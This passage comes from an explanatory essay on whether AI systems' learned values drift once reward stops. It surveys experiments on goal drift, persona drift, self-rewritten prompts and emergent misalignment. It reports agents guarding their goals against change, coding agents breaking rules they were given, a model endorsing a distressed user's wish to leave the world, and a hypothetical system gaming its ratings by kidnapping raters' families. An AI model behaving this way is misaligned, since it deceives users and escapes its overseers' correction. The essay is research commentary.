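Now suppose the system keeps learning but every reward is zero. Each candid reply removes a tenth of candour's remaining value, leaving 5 × 0.9ⁿ after n replies, which is about 1.7 after ten and 0.6 after twenty. If the system values flattery at +2, it will start to flatter after nine candid replies, when the value of candour has fallen to 1.94. Flattery has earned no reward, but its value is still +2 because the system hasn't tried it yet.

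This decay depends on the algorithm treating a missing reward as a reward of zero. Behdin and colleagues write that when reward is entirely absent "there is nothing to learn from". Without a value for r, a learner can't calculate r − V, so V doesn't change.

When the reward is exactly zero, a small difference in the algorithm can determine whether a system's dispositions hold or wander. In the rule α × r × g, a zero reward makes the whole product zero, so the dispositions hold. Many versions of the rule subtract b, the reward the learner expected, giving α × (r − b) × g. If b is still 5 when the rewards drop to zero, every update makes the latest action a little less likely, whatever it was. These changes cancel out on average, but not exactly, so the dispositions wander at random until b has also fallen to zero.

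With standing reward, the system behaves like the ascetic. If users punish each unwelcome truth with −2, its value for candour turns negative at the twelfth punishment. Something similar happened with Composer, which once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. Standing reward ties a value to whatever the reward favours, which for a commercial system depends on how customers react.

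A system can also learn in use without any reward. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one method. A user's follow-up message often shows what was wrong with the previous reply, and a model that has seen the follow-up can usually do better. The method trains the model to give that better reply from the start. No one has to score the replies, and in tests the model got better at following instructions without losing other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* proposes a related way of learning from text, such as error messages.

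In the formula, a target t that the model infers from the text replaces the reward r, and V moves towards t. If users keep asking for gentler answers, the target for candour falls, and the value falls with it. The system's values would track what its users seem to want, including users who want something bad, rather than decaying like those of an unrewarded learner or being pulled by a drive. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses part of this problem, pointing out that a user's message may justify a change only under certain conditions, or may not be a reliable basis for any lasting change. For example, a request for gentleness from someone newly bereaved shouldn't soften next week's review of a bridge design.

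Catastrophic forgetting is another risk. A model trained further on tax law alone might become less candid, because the training changed weights that also affect candour.

### Fixed weights and a growing record

A language model's conduct can change even if its weights are fixed, because its replies also depend on the text in front of it, which can now be very long. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the view that developers may never need to update a model's weights while it is in use, since that text might eventually hold an employee's first six months of experience.

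Feedback can also reach a model through stored text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with fixed weights and a separate memory system that receives feedback after each task. This feedback may be as slight as a customer confirming that a problem is solved. After a failure, the memory system may receive the correct sequence of actions. Such an agent has something like standing reward.

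The effect lasts only as long as the text does. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that a model may improve after reading a user's feedback but loses the improvement when the feedback is gone. In the formula, V stays at +5, and the record adds to it or subtracts from it. If the record subtracts 6, the system flatters, and if someone deletes the record, the system is candid again. Similarly, the rats wanted salt only while their brains registered a shortage.

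The effect of a record that nobody deletes is harder to predict, especially if the system writes it. Suppose an assistant rewrites its notes about how to behave after every session, and each rewrite moves them one random step. As in the earlier toy model, the notes drift further and further from where they began. But the same fixed weights read and rewrite the notes each time. If the assistant's trained dispositions also lead it to move the notes a tenth of the way back to their starting point at each rewrite, the notes stay close to it. The weights would then limit drift in the notes, as innate drives supposedly limit drift in learned values.

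They might equally do the reverse. Developers first train a language model to continue text in the same style, so if its notes have become slightly harsh, it may write slightly harsher ones. We can't tell from theory alone which tendency is stronger.

### Concepts without a reaction to check them

The most important argument that an AI system's values would be unsettled applies even if nothing inside the system changes. People want such systems to promote flourishing, or to be helpful. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes concepts like these as fuzzy bundles of associations. The associations agree in familiar cases but can conflict in unfamiliar ones, such as when someone asks whether an AI system that defers to people's wishes should talk an unhappy fundamentalist out of his religion.

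Suppose a system scores how well people are flourishing as

w × happiness + (1 − w) × freedom

and that happiness and freedom were always equal in its training cases. If both were 8, the score is 8 whatever w is. Training therefore can't determine w, and two systems could finish with identical records, one with w at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. Then someone invents a treatment that makes people blissful and obedient, with happiness at +10 and freedom at −10. The first system scores it +4 and recommends it. The second scores it −4 and warns against it.

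Byrnes thinks a person in this position would keep imagining the treated people and checking her innate reactions until she reached a view. He thinks what an AI system without those reactions would do instead depends on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing. Or it might replace its old, muddled concept with new ones that it has no feelings about, and so become indifferent to what it used to care about.

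Beren Millidge, replying to the essay, doubted that the difference is so great. Models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unusual moral cases, and they seem to draw on moral intuitions in doing so. Those intuitions come from several sources, including similar cases in the training text, what people have written about morality, and later training on a written set of principles. He conceded that they might be defective compared with human ones, but didn't see why they must be. He would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

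The example of the blissful treatment supports Millidge's view. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is about much the same thing, and a language model has presumably been trained on many student essays about it. Human writing contains many cases where happiness and freedom conflict, so a model that learned from it wouldn't have been left with an arbitrary w. Byrnes anticipates this point, saying that science fiction and people's reactions to it make many strange cases familiar to a language model, but that the future will also bring truly new ones, just as the present would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

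Millidge countered him with the example of the ancient Egyptians. By their standards, modern people fail badly at worshipping Ra, so it isn't clear that humans extend their own concepts well to new circumstances. The Egyptians might have come to agree with us after enough reflection, but Millidge notes that we would say so whether or not it was true.

Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about part of this wrongly. He thinks current language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate human writing. He worries about later systems, in which training by reward may outweigh or replace imitation. His argument therefore gives much less reason to worry about current chatbots than it first appears to.

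A person's horror at the treated people comes at least partly from her genes, so it can conflict with everything her teachers told her about flourishing. But a model's moral intuitions and its concept of flourishing come from the same training. Comparing them can expose an inconsistency, but not a distortion that affects both in the same way.

### A character with gaps

The 2025 essay *the void*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, gives another reason to expect unsettled values. A network that has learned to predict text can continue the words of almost any character. Before chatbots were common, researchers at Anthropic wrote sample conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, and used them to get a network to play that part. No such assistant existed at the time, so the network had to imitate a character defined by little more than a few virtues and a polite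 manner.

On nostalgebraist's account, this left a gap where the character's inner life should be, and networks fill it with whatever they have, including stories about robots, the manner of earlier chatbots, and articles predicting that AI systems will turn on their makers. If so, an assistant with fixed weights could still behave like a different person in each unfamiliar setting, because the surrounding text would supply the missing parts. Each new generation of models also learns from writing about the last one, so the character can drift from version to version, much as the group in the earlier toy model drifted even though no member strayed far from the rest.

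Gaps in a character's description matter less if most ways of filling them lead to similar behavior. Readers could predict how Sherlock Holmes would behave at almost any crime scene, even though they know nothing about his views on farm subsidies. Developers have also written much fuller descriptions of the characters they want, which leave fewer gaps but can't cover every situation.

### Why an agent might guard its goals

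The opposing argument is that a capable agent would deliberately keep its values fixed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who could alter it to enjoy burning them. The agent would resist the change because its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect. Omohundro expects systems with nearly any goal to reason this way. Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

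Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three ways an agent might evaluate a change to its own goals. Suppose the book-loving agent can save 60 of 100 threatened books as it is, but will burn all 100 if the arsonist alters it.

An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time compares saving 60 books with burning 100 and enjoying it, so it accepts the alteration. An agent that judges by its present goal, but doesn't realise that the alteration will change its conduct, expects to save 60 books either way, so it has no reason to refuse. Only an agent that judges by its present goal and foresees its changed conduct compares 60 books saved with none and turns the arsonist down. Everitt and colleagues prove that the option to self-modify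 is harmless for the third kind of agent but not for the other two.

The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best available plan, and that the world responds only to what the agent does, never directly to what it wants. Suppose a patron breaks the second assumption by offering to rescue 80 of the books if the agent stops caring about books. The agent would then serve its goal better by giving it up, since 80 is more than 60. Bostrom lists exceptions of this sort, such as an agent that changes its goals to become a more trustworthy partner. The second assumption is also doubtful for AI systems, because developers look for signs of what a model wants and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

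Perfect planning is an even stronger assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent with small imperfections can get steadily worse by modifying itself and gradually lose initially good goals. Each slightly flawed version designs the next, so the flaws compound. If each modification preserved 99 per cent of what mattered, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 modifications.

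Early experiments with self-modification look imperfect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own weights to get better at maths. In one series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The work has not been peer reviewed, and every session started from the original weights, so errors could not accumulate from one session to the next. The edits also concerned mathematical ability, which a model can check much more easily than whether it still holds a value such as a love of books.

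### Does the argument apply?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) think the argument fails even for ideal agents. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent is irrational about means only if it has a goal and neglects what the goal requires. Abandoning a goal isn't irrational in this way, because the agent still has the goal until it abandons it, and afterwards has no goal to neglect. For example, someone who gives up learning Greek makes no mistake by not buying a Greek dictionary the next day.

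This seems right if the change of mind happens all at once, but it is less convincing if the arsonist's alteration takes a week to work. On the day the agent accepts the alteration, it still wants to save books, and accepting is a very poor way to save them. So even with the timing problem, agents have a reason to refuse changes they can see coming.

Drift, however, is a change that nobody chose and often nobody foresaw. An agent can't refuse a shift it hasn't noticed, and if it judges each small shift only by the goals it has now, it may approve of the shift after the fact. To resist drift, it would need some record of its earlier goals and a reason to trust that record over its present judgment.

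Today's models may also lack the kind of goals that the argument requires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says the argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future. His example is a man several years into a disarmament project who turns down a meditation workshop because it would leave him at peace with the world as it is. A commenter on the essay gives a different kind of example, in which a man considers wearing a mask because his quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. His dislike affects him when he smells something, but it gives him no reason to reject a plan that would stop him from noticing the smell.

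Much of a chatbot's character could be like that dislike. A disposition to answer politely shapes each reply but includes no plan to be polite next year. An agent that works for hours on a program does pursue a goal over time, but the goal usually comes from a user's request and ends with the task. Byrnes expects this to change, because he thinks a system with no desires about the future couldn't accomplish much. If he is right, goal preservation will become more relevant as systems become more capable.

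Even then, he doesn't treat it as certain, because an agent can have other desires that make it accept changes to its goals, as people do when they hope to grow wiser. The commenter who described the foul-smelling passage answers that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, but that a far more intelligent system would.

An agent whose weights are fixed during use has little to protect from change except its notes. The motive to protect its desires becomes important if the system is still learning or expects more training. It might then avoid situations that would change its desires, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. It might also do things he cannot, such as lowering its own learning rate or building a successor with the same desires and different learning code. In the formula, it would choose to set α to zero while V was still +5.

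The values it locked in would depend on when it acted. Byrnes points out that the result could depend on which desires happened to form earlier in training, or even on the random numbers that started the process. If the candid system had acted after nine unrewarded replies, it would have locked in a preference for flattery.

### Reflection without approval

People's values often change because they think about them. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that a reflective AI system's values mostly wouldn't change this way unless it had something like approval reward.

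Without approval reward, an agent judges a desire only by what it helps to achieve, so reflection gives it no reason to disown its existing goals. In people, approval reward creates conflict between considered desires and urges, so they can want sweets while wishing they didn't. Reflection helps the considered desires win, sometimes with dramatic results. An agent without approval reward has no such conflict, so Byrnes expects reflection to make it better at pursuing what it already wants and to change little else. It could still be torn between two desires, as a person might be when choosing between two good restaurants.

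Language models complicate the prediction because they have no innate reward for approval but learned from the writing of people who do, and Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. Some researchers find this reassuring, while others call the behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. Asked who is right, Byrnes writes "Beats me", partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

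Copying people could make a model's values less stable in one respect. If a model has picked up people's tendency to seek approval, it has probably also picked up their willingness to be persuaded, and the user's approval is the most obviously at stake. The values it expresses could then shift towards each user's and return to where they started with every new conversation.

Byrnes's prediction also has an exception, which he calls an ontological crisis: an agent learns that the world doesn't contain the things its goal was about, or doesn't fit the categories it had assumed. Someone who has devoted her life to saving souls and then stops believing in souls may be determined to keep her goal, but she still has to decide what, if anything, it was really about.

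The flourishing problem explains how Byrnes can expect an AI system to defend its values fiercely and also expect those values to go astray. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that the agent's goal will stay the same and go on directing what it does. Byrnes worries that the system may apply an unchanged concept, such as "flourishing", to new cases in ways its makers would reject. The system with w at 0.7 can keep that number fixed indefinitely and recommend the blissful treatment every time someone asks. If its makers would have chosen 0.3, each safeguard against drift also makes the mistake harder to correct.

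## What do experiments on artificial agents show?

Few researchers have taken reward away from an artificial learner to see what happens to the goals it has learned. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) did so in *Value Internalization*, an early study with a very simple learner. It moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carried none. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver's rewards stopped, but the learner kept learning.

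The learner had become good at finding the green square by the time its caregiver left, but it soon stopped going there. An identical learner whose caregiver stayed kept improving until its score was close to the best possible.

While the caregiver was present, a four-step trip earned the learner a reward of 0.4 minus an effort penalty of 0.045 per step, for a total of 0.22. After she left, the same trip earned −0.18, so the learner did better by turning in circles. Unlike in the earlier example of candour, where every reward fell to zero, the mild effort penalty remained and trained the learner out of what the caregiver had taught. This penalty was the nearest thing in the experiment to an innate drive, and it made the learned behaviour less stable.

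Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also built a learner with a second network, which learned to predict how much the caregiver would reward each action. When she left, these predictions replaced her reward. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another version, a second player could reach the green square only after the learner moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player got there. After she left, the learner with the second network kept helping, while the ordinary learner stopped.

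The predictions had to be accurate, though. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward but reached the green square less and less often. In one case it learned to go round in loops. This is specification gaming, or scoring well on a reward function in ways its designers didn't intend. The internal reward kept the learner's behaviour steady, but it wasn't the behaviour the caregiver had wanted.

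Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then tested them on grids with five. The learner most like today's chatbots had its weights fixed after training. It kept what it had learned and managed some of the harder grids. Another learner practised on the harder grids for 6,000 more rounds, with only its internal reward to learn from, and did significantly better. Its score did not differ significantly from that of a learner that still received the caregiver's real reward.

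It isn't clear whether the fixed learner lacked skill or motivation. The score depends on reaching the green square, so a learner that headed for the square but got stuck behind an obstacle would score as badly as one that had stopped pursuing it. I suspect the fixed learner lacked skill more than motivation, since nothing had happened to change what it pursued.

A released language model is in much the same position as the fixed learner, because developers release it without the network that predicted raters' preferences. The comparison is loose, since a 5×5 grid can contain only one or two things worth pursuing. Nobody seems to have followed up the study directly with anything larger.

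### Goals that come from a prompt

Most experiments on language models concern goals that someone gave them in writing. A developer can put a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. Goal drift occurs when the model departs from that goal during a long task.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks served one goal or the other. The model then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change. If a model invests 80 per cent of its budget in line with its goal without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score is 0.2.

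When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the model's one and only goal.

The models did worse when they had to switch goals than when they had to keep one. In another version, they had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of cutting emissions, then identify when they had made enough money and switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already had.

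Arike and colleagues tested whether the models had drifted only because they lost track of an instruction far back in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless fragment repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with examples of the model replying in gibberish, drift rose with the number of examples. The models seem to have been copying their own past behavior, although Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

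Newer models are much better at the original task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found hardly any drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models worked out the correct goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

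The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models were told to see insured patients first, most recovered from a bad record. But the record sometimes outweighed a new instruction. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

In these experiments, systems with fixed weights sometimes corrected their notes and sometimes continued whatever pattern the notes contained, depending on the model and the task. The experiments also suggest that such a system can pick up another system's bad habits just by reading its work.

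These experiments provide much less evidence about the effects of reward that has ended. Presumably no developer had rewarded these models for reducing an imaginary fund's emissions, so they had not been trained to pursue that specific goal. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in prompts, not goals acquired in training. Training does show in the models' general habits. For example, the emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, as when a trustee explained that pensioners were depending on the fund's returns.

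### When an instruction conflicts with training

If training gives a model values that last without reward, those values should affect its behaviour when an instruction conflicts with them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of 12 programming tasks and a written rule that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments arguing for the other value, some written as friendly tips from a colleague and others as warnings about regulators.

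In one version, the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check so that the program would run faster. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs, and a second model judged the violations deliberate. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The results for privacy were similar. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly anonymised users' records even when the rule forbade it, but they almost never exposed records that the rule required them to protect.

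The prompt moved the models' behaviour away from what they were trained to favour, but over the course of a dozen tasks their behaviour moved back. This looks quite like a pull, and it operated without any reward.

Without the comments, however, the models mostly kept to the rule, so the weights alone rarely caused violations, and some of the violations look like mistakes. Grok Code Fast 1 also moved the opposite way on privacy, exposing records after comments argued that this would make the data more useful. We also don't know which stage of training was responsible. Reward may have taught these models to care about security, but they could also have learned to from the many warnings programmers have written about leaving passwords in code.

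### Drifting out of character

A chatbot's values are closer to its usual character than to its policy for an imaginary fund. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from that character. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while producing a reply. One direction in these numbers separated the ordinary assistant from the more fantastical roles, so a model's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

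Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near their usual character in conversations about programming or editing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether the model was conscious. This sometimes led to harmful responses, as when Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

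Lu and colleagues call this drift, but it doesn't seem to accumulate as the steps do in the toy model. The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model ended up, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved. If each message pushed the model a little further from wherever it already was, the content should have predicted the movement better. So the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, much as the admirers in the earlier example followed one person wherever she went.

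A conversation can also return a model to its usual character. Qwen 3 32B began one conversation in the role of a broker of illegal financial tips and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for some ordinary explanations, and the model's activations returned to their usual range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns. The ordinary requests brought back its usual character without any reward or change to its weights.

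Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the movement directly, by raising a model's position to a chosen minimum whenever it fell lower. The models then gave nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to talk them into playing a harmful role, and they did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

In the toy model's terms, this is a wall and involves no drive. It depends on someone finding the right direction and putting the wall in a sensible place. A model can also have an assistant-like manner without having good values. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between a model's position along this direction and how often it gave harmful answers, and angel personas were about as far from the assistant as demon personas were.

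All three models were fairly small, none had been trained in extended reasoning, and the users were simulated. The largest commercial models may have a more stable character.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

An assistant that edits its own notes could drift even if its weights never change. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty prompt. In some runs the model was told to improve itself, in others it was told to make itself happier, and in the rest it was given no goal. After each draft, the model could hold test conversations with a copy of itself that used the new prompt, then adopt the draft, reject it or declare that it had finished.

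The experiment had 54 runs. Two Claude models signalled that they were finished in every run, usually after a few rewrites. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs, so Stroganov let one of them continue for 101 rewrites. In that run, about 30 per cent of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new each time, but honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring, as they did in the prompts of all six models.

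The answers changed even less than the words. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, from the first to the ninety-sixth, and generated answers to the same question under the prompts before and after each one. A judge that wasn't told which prompt produced which answer showed no reliable preference in any of the 20 cases. The same weights produced all the answers, so this is some evidence that fixed weights can limit drift in a system's notes, in this case its prompts.

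The happiness runs are less reassuring. In one of them, GPT-4o's early prompts said that, as an AI, it didn't experience emotions in the human sense. By the tenth rewrite the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI, and by the twentieth it was about finding joy in the boundless dance of existence. A system might keep praising honesty long after it has lost track of the facts it is supposed to be honest about. Stroganov also notes that he measured the values stated in the prompts, not whether the models act on them.

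*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a 2026 study, reports that the values assigned to programming agents, such as openness or conservation, affected how well they performed. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could edit them. The edited statements grew longer and more specific to the task. The scores alone don't show why the gap was narrower with editing. The agents may have been returning to dispositions from training, or the task may have favoured the same working habits whatever values an agent started with.

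Assigned values may not take hold in the first place. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave models 1,200 personas based on real answers to the World Values Survey and had them argue about subjects such as unions and retirement. Each persona kept a record of its past discussions and how they had affected its views. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. Personas can't drift from values they never held, so the low rate of drift may show only that the models kept behaving as they do by default.

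### Does pretraining act as an anchor?

All these experiments on language models keep the weights fixed. Further training changes the weights, and a model might then revert to what it learned earlier. Its earliest training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining uses far more data than the later training that teaches the model to be polite and to refuse some requests.

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to wear away what a model learned from examples of good behaviour and leave what it learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing the texts it learned from. In their theory, new training changes the model's fit to each body of text in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining text is a thousand times as large as the set of examples of good behaviour, the fit to those examples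 changes about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

Their experiments support the general idea. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training models back towards their earlier behaviour was consistently easier than training them forward. Models trained more thoroughly in the new behaviour also lost it faster at first. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. However, Ji and colleagues didn't have the resources to test it across the whole course of a model's training, and their theory rests on an assumption about how data are distributed that they haven't verified.

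If they are right, pretraining does exert a pull, but it works very differently from hunger. Hunger acts on a person every day, whereas this pull appears only when someone trains the model again, perhaps for an unrelated purpose. It also tends to undo the values that developers added, and the pretrained model it leads back to has no single set of values.

Other experiments seem at first to contradict the idea of a return. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48. When the training presented the same code as material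 for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the model must have been responding to what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

The shift can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The model also became less honest in general, with its score on a test of honesty falling from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

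One explanation for why narrow harmful training affects a model's behaviour so broadly is that the model already has an internal representation of the kinds of people who write text, and the new examples shift its estimate of which kind it is supposed to be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that correspond to different characters and existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during the training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

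Two other findings fit this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the damage is uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predict which questions will be worst affected. When Lu and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and steered them towards the assistant, the models began to describe themselves as therapists and consultants. So the assistant seems to be made largely from helpful human characters already learned in pretraining.

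If so, the two sets of results are compatible. Pretraining gives a model a large stock of characters, later training selects one, and further training can easily select another. Pretraining would then act more as a limit on which characters a model can adopt than as a pull towards any one of them. The limit would be wide, because human writing includes both saints and poisoners, and a model could switch from one to the other while staying within what it learned.

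None of this shows that a lack of drives causes emergent misalignment. Its spread could come entirely from shared weights, as catastrophic forgetting does, and a lasting reward wouldn't change that. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears in models of many sizes and families but that its cause is still disputed.

### Which results are about values?

The goal-drift experiments test whether a model keeps following its prompt, but they don't reveal its values. Stroganov's experiment has the opposite limitation, because it records models' stated values and only briefly checks their behavior.

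Emergent misalignment is closer to a shift in values, since it changes a model's answers on many subjects, including some that the training didn't cover. But measurements of it are unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate can't distinguish a model with worse values from one that has become generally less capable. The programming experiments by Saebo and colleagues may offer the best evidence of a lasting value, because the models acted on a preference that went against their instructions, and often said they were doing so.

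A single answer reveals little about a model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes that a model's weights set the centre of a range of values and that the context determines where in the range each answer falls. On this view, a model that flatters one distressed user may not have changed. But if it was candid in 70 of 100 varied situations last year and is candid in 40 of the same 100 now, the centre has moved. Few of these experiments test models in a wide enough range of situations to detect such a shift.

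The caregiver experiment is the only one here that compares otherwise equal learners with and without standing reward, and its learners could do little more than turn and walk. There seems to be no such comparison for language models. Researchers could run one by giving three copies of a model the same narrow, harmful training. They would then fix the weights of one copy and let the other two keep learning from the same conversations, one with a standing reward for honesty and the other with no reward. If only the rewarded copy became honest again, the reward would be pulling it back. If both learning copies recovered, the conversations or the pretraining would be enough to explain the recovery.

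## Would lasting drives keep an AI system's values in place?

Several researchers have proposed giving AI systems something like hunger, fear or compassion. They disagree about what such a drive should reward and whether it should keep changing the system once it is in use. Not all of them were trying to keep values stable.

### What the drives would be

Sarma and Hay begin with the example of a household robot that correctly infers that the family's cat is nutritious but has not learned that the family cares about it. A system that learns people's values by watching them has to start with some assumption about those values, and a better assumption leads to fewer such mistakes while it learns. Sarma and Hay suggest basing this assumption on emotions that people share with other mammals, such as attachment, anxiety, anger and playfulness.

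Unlike a standing reward, a starting assumption normally loses influence as evidence arrives. If the robot gives its first guess as much weight as 10 observations of the family, the guess accounts for half of its estimate after 10 observations and 1 per cent after 990. The starting assumption would permanently limit the robot's values only if the designers had ruled out some values regardless of what the robot observed.

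The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went further in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), proposing robots that have to keep themselves in working order. Soft materials full of sensors would register pressure and damage, and the robot would act to keep its condition within safe bounds. They make the robot vulnerable on purpose because they think things can matter to a machine only if it can be harmed. Such a robot could learn from the kind of reward that Keramati and Gutkin describe, and it would keep receiving that reward as long as it ran.

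Byrnes considers a future system that learns as he thinks the brain does, with a reward function that includes something like human social instincts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he argues that this reward must depend on what the system is thinking. If it depends only on the system's visible actions and their results, he expects the system to turn against its makers. He doesn't think a reward that depends on thoughts is enough by itself, because a curiosity drive also depends on what the learner is thinking, and he expects that drive to make matters worse.

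Another approach uses no reward and fixes the importance of each value in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, argue that signals such as hunger are "insufficient" because they mostly trigger reactions and can't settle a conflict between, say, achievement and pleasure. Their system, ValuePlanner, controls a character in a simulated home using seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten, each with a fixed weight. A language model proposes goals and criticises them, and a conventional planning program works out the steps.

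Suppose that tidying a room adds 4 to stewardship and 1 to achievement, while playing a game adds 5 to pleasure. A character with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.1 each for achievement and pleasure scores tidying at 3.3 and the game at 0.5, so it tidies. If the weights for stewardship and pleasure are swapped, tidying scores 0.5 and the game scores 4, so the character plays the game.

Zhang and colleagues tested five characters, each from two starting conditions. ValuePlanner averaged 17.1 on the weighted total, compared with 11.9 for a system driven by needs. It still took bodily needs into account, since a character that prized achievement slept first when it was exhausted. But ValuePlanner was designed to maximise the weighted total, and a language model did the judging. When the judge tried to infer each character's priorities from its behaviour, the two systems did about equally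 well.

The weights also couldn't drift, because they were constants in the program. But the language model still determined what counted as stewardship, and it could get that wrong in a home unlike any described in its training data.

### If reward keeps reshaping desires

Constant weights avoid a problem that Byrnes thinks any system with standing reward will face. Suppose an assistant gets +1 whenever a user rates it highly and 0 otherwise. Honest help earns a high rating 80 per cent of the time, flattery 90 per cent and threats 100 per cent. Training has left the assistant with values of 0.9 for honesty, 0.5 for flattery and 0 for threats, so it starts out honest. If it keeps learning and occasionally tries each behaviour, these values move towards 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Its desires come to match the reward function more closely, and it ends up threatening people.

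In Byrnes's version, the system kidnaps the families of the people who rate it. This is specification gaming, which can happen even when the learning algorithm works perfectly. Rewarding signs of happiness instead of ratings doesn't help much, because the system could force people to smile or alter them so that they always smile. Byrnes invites readers to write a reward function that would make a system support human well-being, and promises to explain how the system could game it.

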